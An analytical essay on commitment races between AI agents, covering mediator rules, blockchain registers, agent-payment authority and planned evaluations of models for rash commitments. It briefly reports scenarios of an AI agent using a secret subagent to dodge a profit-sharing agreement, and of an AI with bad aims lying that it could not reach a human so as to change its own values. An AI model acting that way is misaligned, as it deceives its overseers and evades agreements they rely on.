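Economists have designed procedures for agents that can't agree on a rule. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit Eric van Damme with first studying agents that bring different notions of fairness to the same bargain. In his procedure, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each agent names a rule. The procedure removes every division that would give an agent more than its own rule does. The agents then apply their rules to the remaining divisions, and the process repeats.

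Suppose A names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B names the Nash rule. A can no longer get more than 66.7, and when it applies its rule again with this lower maximum, it gets only 57.1. Further rounds reduce this to 53.3, then 51.6, and eventually 50, while B's claim stays at 50 throughout, so A gains nothing by naming the rule that seemed to favour it.

Van Damme let agents name only rules with certain properties, such as treating agents in identical positions alike. Trockel's *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002) dropped this restriction and allowed any number of agents. His procedure also supports the Nash rule.

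Other procedures support other rules, as the title of *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) suggests, so these results don't settle the dispute in favour of the Nash rule. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a single procedure that leads to the Nash solution if agents can never revise their claims, and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can always do so. A would therefore want a mediator that allowed revisions, and B would want one that didn't. They would then be fighting over the procedure instead of the rule, with the same 16.7 units at stake.

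Agents might more easily accept a compromise procedure, such as the one Anbarci and Yi (1992) propose in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, which improves the starting point round by round until nothing is left to gain. A simple way to do this is to guarantee each agent the lower of the two amounts the rival rules would give it. In the example, A is guaranteed 50 and B 33.3, which leaves 16.7. Each agent could use all of the remainder, so both rules now divide it equally, and the agents end up with about 58.3 and 41.7.

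But this version would reward extreme proposals. If A named a rule that always gave everything to A, and B named the Nash rule, A would be guaranteed 50 after the first round, 75 after the second and 87.5 after the third. B would be guaranteed nothing in any round, and A would end up with nearly all the computing power. The mediator would have to limit which rules the agents could name, and they could then race over those limits.

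### Soto's objections

In an online discussion of decision theory, one participant suggested that two agents in a complicated conflict could each promise to follow a trusted third party's advice if the other did the same. They wouldn't have to consult the third party if both could work out what the advice would be. The participant thought such symmetric promises would avoid commitment races, which arise because each agent commits separately.

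Martín Soto, who has written about commitment races, replied that anyone who assumes agents will make only symmetric commitments has already assumed there is no race. Agents can also race over whether to limit themselves to symmetric commitments. If B has promised to bind itself only together with A, A can still bind itself alone, and B must then decide how to respond.

Another proposal is for agents to keep the commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew who they were or what they valued. Behind it, they would have had no wish to start a destructive race. Soto asks what happens if most minds find five different veils natural. Each would lead to slightly different results, so an agent that does best under the third might commit early to accepting only that one if it expects the other agents to give in.

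The computing-power example shows how two sensible veils can lead to different splits. Suppose neither agent knows whether it will be A or B, and both want the worse position to be as good as possible. If they count units of computing power, they choose 50–50, which is the Nash split. If they count the fraction each gets of the most it could get, they choose 66.7–33.3, which gives both two-thirds and is the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. Choosing between the veils therefore means choosing between these two rules.

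Soto also doubts that every agent would renounce aggression behind a veil. An agent might think it has some chance of becoming a powerful agent with an enormous amount to gain from aggressive commitments, such as one whose satisfaction grows exponentially with the number of paperclips it owns. That gain could outweigh what a weaker agent would lose. The other side of the discussion answered that the aggressive commitment would then be the best outcome. Soto disagreed, since he doesn't want everything turned into paperclips. They disagree about what a mediator should aim for, but the dispute also gives agents with modest values a reason to be wary of some veils.

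He claims that no solution works on paper for all agents, whatever they believe about one another. He sees no reason to rule out agents that expect others to give in, though he agrees that such expectations are slightly less likely than more common-sense ones. He does not claim that such races are inevitable, and he allows that a veil might mostly solve the problem for the agents that will actually exist.

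### What could weaken the race

The best time to choose a rule is before the agents know whom it will favour. If each agent is equally likely to be the one that can use only 50 units, both rules give it an expected 50, and it has no reason to fight for either. If an agent thinks it has a 60% chance of being in A's position, it expects to gain only about 3.3 from the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, compared with 16.7 if it were certain. *Boomerang*, the post that proposed a tentative period for commitments, likewise recommends adopting its protocol early, because agents will oppose it once they have a strategic advantage that lets them commit more ruthlessly.

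An established mediator also has an advantage over alternatives because agents want to use the one that others use. *Boomerang* relies on this network effect to keep its shared system in use. It suggests first persuading a few of the most important agents, after which others may follow. Members could then penalise anyone who makes commitments elsewhere. However, imposing penalties is a burden that each member would rather leave to the others. Penalties also work better against smart contracts, which are easy to identify, than against an agent that merely stakes its reputation on a demand. The network effect can protect a bad rule as well as a good one, which gives the backers of each rule a reason to race to establish it.

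Some rules may stand out, as an equal split does between agents in identical positions. Human history also provides a long record of which ideas of fairness have worked, including between people from different cultures. That record could help AI systems that all learn from it, but it helps less when several ideas stand out, as in the computing-power example.

Even then, agents have fewer rules than divisions to fight over. Stastny and colleagues compare an outcome that gives two agents 15 and 10 with one that gives them 1 and 11. No impartial rule would choose the second, because it has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for whoever gets least. If agents must justify their demands with an impartial rule, they have to give up many of the greediest ones. In the computing-power example, A might still claim 75 by arguing that both agents should fall equally far short of the most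 they could get. A rule that only maximises the total wouldn't exclude any full division there, because they all add up to 100.

### Nesov's shared contract

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, has suggested that agents let a shared computation decide for them. He calls it a contract, or an adjudicator if it is an agent. Before anyone has computed the result, each agent commits to following it. The contract can be much smaller and simpler than the agents, so they can understand it thoroughly without understanding each other. Agents could also share many contracts, each governing some narrow part of their behaviour, as laws and social norms do among people.

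On this view, a commitment race happens when agents fail to establish a lasting contract. They should decide whether to adopt a contract and not reconsider once they see what it requires them to do. If A and B have both bound themselves to a contract before they meet, neither can gain by locking in a demand when they meet.

Soto said he had never fully understood the idea. He thought it might help already sufficiently nice agents start coordinating, but not solve the problem in general. Nesov answered that it had nothing to do with niceness. He sees the question as how agents establish coordination at all, and thinks contracts describe what coordination looks like once they have.

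That answer does little to resolve the meta-level race, since a contract only prevents races among agents that have already adopted it. It also depends on how well agents can predict what the contract will compute. A contract that applies the Nash rule is easy to understand, but A can see that it will get 50 and may hold out for a different contract. If neither agent can tell which rule the contract will use, A expects 58.3 and B expects 41.7, and each has less reason to object. But an agent may not want to bind itself to a computation whose results it can't foresee. A simple contract that ends by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two rules would be easy to check, and its outcome would be impossible to predict, but the agents would still have to agree on which two rules to include.

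### How much a race over rules costs

Moving the race to the level of rules is worthwhile if the agents lose less by racing over rules. Suppose again that the agents are in identical positions, and that one rule gives A a share of 50 + g while another gives B a share of 50 + g. Each agent either insists on the rule that favours it or stays open. If both stay open, they split the 100 equally. If only one insists, it gets its rule.

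The agents' expected payoffs depend heavily on what happens when both insist. If they have bound themselves so firmly that they can make no other deal, they get nothing. If they merely fail to agree on a mediator, they fall back on the 70–30 game, where each expects 42 in the mixed equilibrium. The table shows each agent's expected payoff in equilibrium before either has committed to a rule.

| Shares under the disputed rules | If failure leaves nothing | If failure leads to the 70–30 game |
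|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| 55–45 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| 58–42 | 48.7 | 42 |
| 70–30 | 42 | 42 |

Agents lose little by disputing similar rules, and in every row they do at least as well as the 42 they expect without a mediator. But they insist much more often when failure leads back to the 70–30 game. With shares of 55–45, both insist 39% of the time, compared with 1% when failure leaves them with nothing. Once the shares are more unequal than 58–42, each agent prefers the old race to accepting the other's rule, so both insist and they never use a mediator.

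The column for total failure looks better only because it assumes that each agent correctly judges how likely the other is to insist. Two overly optimistic agents can lose everything over the difference between 52 and 48, just as they could over 70. A race over rules is therefore safest when the disputed rules are close together and agents can still change their minds if they find they have chosen different ones.

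The same logic applies when agents race over the procedure for choosing the rule, then over how to choose that procedure, and so on. If each level halves what an agent can gain by being first, a gain of 16.7 units falls to 8.3, then 4.2, then 2.1. An agent that would lose 3 units by committing in a hurry would stop racing once the gain fell to 2.1. But the gain may not shrink. An agent that can foresee which rule each procedure leads to has as much to gain by choosing the procedure as by choosing the rule. The regress is more likely to end because agents can't tell which option favours them than because they run out of things to disagree about.

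Safe Pareto improvements raise the same question, since agents that want to soften a clash may insist on different ways of doing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among the main risks to such schemes. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that it partly recreates the original bargaining problem, although their guaranteed minimum still holds under their assumptions. In the computing-power example, that minimum is zero for B and 50 for A, because B can't use more than half of the computing power. The guarantee would protect A well but leave the other half in dispute.

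Agents could vote on which mediator to use, as the language models did in CoopEval, where a random draw broke ties. If A and B each voted for the rule that favoured them, the draw would give A 58.3 and B 41.7 on average. But both agents must still be free to accept the result, and an agent that had bound itself to one rule before the vote could not accept the other.

### Rival mediators

Having two good mediators can leave agents worse off than having none. Suppose two mediators in the 70–30 game both follow the punishing rule. If both agents join the same mediator, it waits on their behalf, but if only one joins, it locks in 70 for that agent. If A joins one mediator and B joins the other, both mediators lock in 70 and the agents get nothing. When the agents choose between the mediators at random, this happens half the time, and each agent's expected payoff is 25, compared with 42 if there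 were no mediator.

The mediators could prevent this by recognising each other's members, but they would then need a common division rule for agents that had joined different mediators. If one mediator used the Nash rule and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would have the same dispute as the agents.

Mediators that compete for members can also bring back the reward for speed. Once one agent has joined a punishing mediator, the other will follow as long as it gets more than 30. A mediator therefore mainly needs to attract the first agent, which it can do by promising a larger share. If one mediator offers the first agent 55, a rival can offer 60, and the bidding can continue until the offer is just under 70. The agents would then race to join a mediator, for almost the same prize as in the race the mediator was meant to replace. If the mediators don't punish refusal, an agent that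 stays out can expect 42 from racing, so the bidding would stop at about 58.

*Boomerang* also rewards early commitment, though more mildly. When several efficient outcomes would satisfy a circle of conditional promises, the post suggests giving priority to the agents that committed earlier. A random draw would also break the tie, without encouraging agents to hurry.

Competition between mediators also has benefits, because agents can leave a mediator that charges too much or favours one side, whereas a single dominant mediator could exploit its position. The mediators might therefore compete on price and reliability while agreeing to a common joining date and to shares that don't depend on who joined first. Each would have an incentive to break this agreement, because it could win over the fastest agents by secretly offering them a bonus.

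Slower agents can make the bonus less attractive by refusing to join a mediator that offers one. Suppose a punishing mediator offers the first agent 65, while a neutral one divides the 100 equally. If the other agent insists on half and stays out, the punishing mediator locks in and both get nothing. A fast agent should therefore choose the neutral mediator if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 3/13, or about 23%.

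## Building mediated commitment into AI systems early

Agents have less reason to fight over a mediator's rule when they don't yet know whom it will favour. That is an argument for building mediated commitment into AI systems before they bargain over large stakes. Two further arguments are that nobody can recall an irrevocable commitment, and that the first widely used mediator may be hard to displace. Each is only partly right. (The calculations with the 70–30 game are again illustrations.)

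### How far the timing argument holds

Suppose two developers know that one of their agents will be faster, but not which one. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a clash, racing was worth 55.8 to the faster agent and 34.2 to the slower one. Each developer expects the average, 45, so both would accept an equal split. Once they learn which agent is faster, its developer will refuse that split.

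The developers also have to both sign before they learn whose agent is faster. Suppose B's developer signs a promise to divide equally, which is void unless both sign, and leaves the offer open. A's developer can wait until it learns whose agent is faster, then sign if its own is slower and race if it is faster. It expects 52.9 by waiting, compared with 50 by signing at once, and its waiting leaves B's developer expecting only 42.1. An early offer should therefore expire before anyone knows whose agent is faster.

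This argument fails if developers think they already know whose agent would win. With the same chance of a clash, a developer will refuse an equal split if it believes its agent would win more than about 64% of the races that don't end in a clash. Two leading companies could easily both believe this about their own agents. They may be wrong, since a more capable agent that foresees its rival's demands may give in to them.

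The argument about irrevocable commitments is true by definition, but few of today's agents can bind themselves irrevocably, since their users can usually shut them down. Developers will find it harder to undo what a model has learned in training, or a policy that many other systems rely on. The same argument is also a reason not to rush, since permanently joining a mediator is itself an irrevocable commitment.

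Evidence on whether the first system wins is mixed. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data, in November 2024 (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The road to agentic commerce*). Google later designed a payment protocol that can extend it (IBM, *AI gets a wallet*), so an early standard can become the base for later ones. But *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026), a payments news site's guide for merchants, predicts that no single protocol for AI shopping will win.

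A merchant can cope with this by supporting several protocols. Agents are worse off, because two agents that have joined different punishing mediators may clash unless the mediators recognise each other's members. So agreeing early on how mediators will recognise one another may matter more than which mediator opens first.

### A register with a reliable clock

A mediator needs a record of what each agent committed to and when, and no agent should be able to alter it. Public blockchains come closest to providing such a record. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a block becomes final after about 12.8 minutes. Whoever proposes a block decides which transactions go into it and in what order, so if two agents publish commitments a second apart, the proposer may decide which came first.

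This matters for the Boomerang protocol, which favours the earlier of two conflicting commitments. In the two-driver example, commitments stayed tentative for one minute. With a period that short on Ethereum, both commitments could freeze before the order of the blocks was final. The tentative period would have to be much longer than 12.8 minutes, and a common deadline would be safer than relying on the order of arrival.

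The register can itself become a target for commitments. Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, analysed a threat that a single block proposer could make. Ethereum's validators, who put up money for the right to run the network, take turns proposing blocks and voting for them. Voters receive part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes. The attack works like this:

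1. The next proposer commits to including only votes that ignore the newest block and support the one before it.
2. Voters who believe this do as they are told, because they would otherwise lose that part of their reward.
3. The newest block drops out of the record, and the proposer can take over its profitable transactions.

Sarenche and colleagues estimate that a successful attack would bring the proposer about €170, or 56% more than the usual reward for a block. The largest group of validators could collect almost €234,000 a day if it did this with every block it proposed. In the simplest version, voters could defeat the attack by refusing together, but an attacker that controls several proposers can rule this out. Sarenche and colleagues propose letting the next committee of voters decide which votes arrived on time, so that no single proposer controls the reward.

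Even a register that nobody could manipulate would not reduce the reward for committing first. A first mover needs its commitment to be public and credible, and a blockchain provides both. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting that player commit first. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), one vendor deploys a contract and all the other agents comply in equilibrium.

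Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, offer a test that designers could use. They call a game resilient if adding commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They applied the test to two schemes that hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that did arrive, which costs the buyer a deposit. The other scheme resists such attacks.

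The 70–30 game fails the test, since whoever commits first gets 70. Ideally, a mediator should turn it into a game that passes. Checking whether a game passes is quick for two agents that see every move, but Landis and Schwartzbach show that it can become intractable with more agents and hidden moves. Sealed commitments are hidden moves, so designers may be able to check only small cases.

### Getting a network to adopt Boomerang

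A programmer could write the Boomerang protocol as a smart contract today. That wouldn't be enough, because an agent could still deploy an ordinary, irrevocable contract on the same blockchain. The network would have to reject such contracts. On Ethereum, enough of the more than one million validators would have to accept that change, and many of them earn money from the network as it is.

They would also have to recognise forbidden commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that no general method can decide what an arbitrary program does. A register could avoid this problem by accepting only commitments based on a few fixed templates, such as "I demand a share of x" or "I wait if you wait". This would be much easier on a new register than on a blockchain that already runs any program its users submit. A small group of large developers, or an international body, might therefore be a more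 realistic host than Ethereum.

### Authority to bind

The mediator must know that an agent has the right to commit its owner. Payment companies have made the most progress on this. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shopper signs an "intent mandate" that limits what the agent may buy, at what price and when. When the agent finds a match, it generates a second mandate that fixes the item and the price. IBM reports that over 60 companies are working with Google on the protocol.

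Another payment protocol, x402, keeps each permission narrow. *The x402 protocol and agentic commerce* (Sava, 2026) describes how a server answers a request with a price, and the agent replies with a signed approval that covers only that quote and expires after a limited time. A single-use number stops anyone from using the approval twice.

A developer could write similar limits for bargaining, such as letting its agent accept any division that gives it at least 40, through one named mediator, until the end of the month. But these protocols authorise payments, which can settle immediately. A mediated commitment may require an agent to wait, or to act only if another agent has made a certain promise, and something must hold the agent to its commitment when it would rather back out. Even for payments, agents' authority was largely untested at the start of 2026. Vorniceanu cites the research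 firm Forrester's view that agents did not yet pay for things without human involvement.

Somebody must also be liable if an agent breaks a commitment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent, if necessary through an intermediary that keeps the name private. The paper, published in January 2025, notes that many online services already verified their users, but that nothing comparable yet existed for interactions between agents.

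### Limits on binding elsewhere

Agents that can commit outside the register have a reason to refuse the mediator, so the register needs some way to discourage outside commitments. This is the hardest part to build, and the closest existing ideas are still proposals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests certificates that list the tools an agent can use, which might include commitment devices, and IDs that link an agent to any subagents it creates. But the paper warns that some facts are impractical or invasive to certify, such as whether an agent has dealt with a particular other agent.

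Certifiers can also fail to do their job. The paper's example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often didn't check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

*Law-Following AI 3* gives an example of how an agent could get around an agreement between developers. Two companies agree to share the profits from advanced AI if both take certain safety measures. One company's agent, which aims to maximise shareholders' wealth, creates a subagent that secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to the shareholders, so the other company has nothing to claim. An agent could similarly use a subagent to make a commitment that its owner has promised not to make.

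Secure hardware would solve part of the problem. Some chips can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement identifying it, which would help an agent show that it is running the program others have read. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such chips, and an agent's owner may have physical access to the machine. The signed statement also covers only one machine, so an agent could run an approved program there and bind itself to a demand on another.

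The register might instead rely on the agents to report each other. An outside commitment helps A only if B learns of it, so B can tell the mediator, which could then keep A's deposit. Since A gains 20 by locking in 70 instead of accepting an equal split, the deposit must be above 20 to deter A if every report succeeds, and above 80 if only a quarter do. A can make reports less likely to succeed by giving B a proof that convinces nobody else, such as a contract signature that only its recipient can check, so that the mediator can't verify B's report.

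### Written policies and lock-out

Developers can influence how their agents commit now. Some already publish documents about how their models should behave. They could use such a document to tell a model to look for a mediator, and to consider what it might learn by waiting, before it makes a commitment it can't undo. If outsiders could audit the document, it would be a partial commitment of the kind in DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining. DiGiovanni also lists tools that might make such commitments easier to check, including methods for examining a model's inner workings.

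The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two ways careless early choices could rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that make bargaining failures less harmful for everyone. In implementation lock-out, early systems or their developers leave later systems unable to make such a change. In incentive lock-out, later systems can still make the change, but at least one no longer has a reason to.

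The Center illustrates implementation lock-out with a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody could approve the change. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to ask, and thinks it would add little risk. That may be optimistic, because an AI with bad aims would have a reason to claim that an unrelated change was a surrogate goal, or that it couldn't reach anybody.

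Taking steps in the wrong order could cause incentive lock-out, for example if an agent fixes its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal. The Center also says that an agent could be at a disadvantage if it commits after another, though it has not settled this question.

The Center plans to test whether current models behave in ways that would cause lock-out. The tests would check, for example, whether a model

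- recommends irreversible commitments, including when a user asks for them
- overlooks a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help
- misunderstands these ideas after reading an explanation, or treats disputed questions about them as settled
- makes a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The Center on Long-Term Risk intends to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to subagents. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside participants at a February workshop stressed the need to look for unambiguously bad behaviour, and that a staff shortage is holding the work back.

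*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives guidance on how to run the tests and what counts as a clear failure. The Center doesn't appear to have published failure rates for any model. It reports anecdotally that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they can help with some research tasks. These anecdotes are weak evidence about how models bargain, since a model could be bad at the theory and still avoid rash commitments.

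The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it isn't sure how much it can learn about later models from today's. It also warns that correcting a failure could have side effects, such as making a model delay commitments that would have helped.

### How early action could backfire

Developers who hurry to agree on a mediator may lock in a bad rule. A somewhat inefficient rule can still be better than racing. If it wasted 8 of the 100 and split the rest equally, each agent would get 46, compared with the 45 that evenly matched agents expect from racing. A lopsided rule is more dangerous, and whoever builds the first mediator may be able to write one. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one learning agent came to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

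The developers could plan to revise the rule later, but agents would then race to influence the revision. Agents would have less reason to race if each change took effect only after a long delay, since they would be less sure whom the change would favour. The developers would also be wise to agree first on the parts that favour nobody, such as a common clock and a format for sealed commitments, and leave the division rule open for longer.

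A developer that restrains its own agent may put it at a disadvantage. If B knows that A will never lock in a demand, B will demand 70 and A will get 30. Without the restraint, A could expect 42 in the mixed equilibrium. A conditional policy is safer. A could use the mediator with any agent whose developer has adopted the same policy, and bargain as before with everyone else. It would then get 50 from the first group and still expect 42 from the second. But developers would have to verify each other's policies, which they can't easily do at present.

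Better tools for commitment also make threats more credible and, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, may make them more attractive. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player can deploy a contract that automatically starts a nuclear war, destroying both players, unless the other hands over a coin. The other player's best response is then to hand it over.

A register could refuse to enforce threats, but a mediator that punishes agents depends on a threat. It is probably safer to allow only a few types of commitment, with a limit on the harm each can do, than to enforce any program an agent submits. Agents could still make threats elsewhere, but the register wouldn't have made this easier. The risk of making threats easier is a good reason not to build general commitment tools first and add safeguards later. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*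 (2023) adds that the same kind of analysis applies wherever agents can credibly commit, so avoiding blockchains would not remove the problem.

More capable AI systems might also solve these problems without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that they will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. It doubts that this is overwhelmingly likely, because early systems or people might rule out the option first, and because skill at other tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. If capable systems are likely to find good solutions, developers can help most now by keeping those systems' options open. That favours simple, reversible steps over an elaborate mediator that later systems would have to keep.

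### Who could act

A single developer can do a fair amount without giving up much. It can test its models for rash commitments, include good material on bargaining in their training data, and review its own rules for accidental lock-out. It can also announce a conditional policy on mediators and wait for others to match it.

Developers could agree on a common register and on how mediators should recognise each other's members. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that AI rivals are already working together on protocols for agents because they consider it essential that agents can communicate. They could discuss commitments as part of that work, but it is easier to agree on a message format than on how their agents will divide gains. Rivals that agree on a division could also face antitrust suits, as the organisers of the medical matches did.

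A standards body would be more neutral. It could define templates for commitments, publish tests of whether a mediator rewards speed, and supervise the organisations that certify agents. It usually can't make anyone comply, but companies that control something agents need often can. Mastercard, for instance, requires AI agents to register and pass verification before making payments on its network.

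A marketplace or payment network could therefore be the first to try mediated commitment on a small scale. It could hold the money that two agents are bargaining over and refuse to pay out on any demand that an agent locked in outside its procedure. Sun and colleagues recommend using blockchains to test how agents coordinate when real money is at stake, and this trial would serve the same purpose. It would also show whether an operator can resist selling faster access when it could earn more by doing so.
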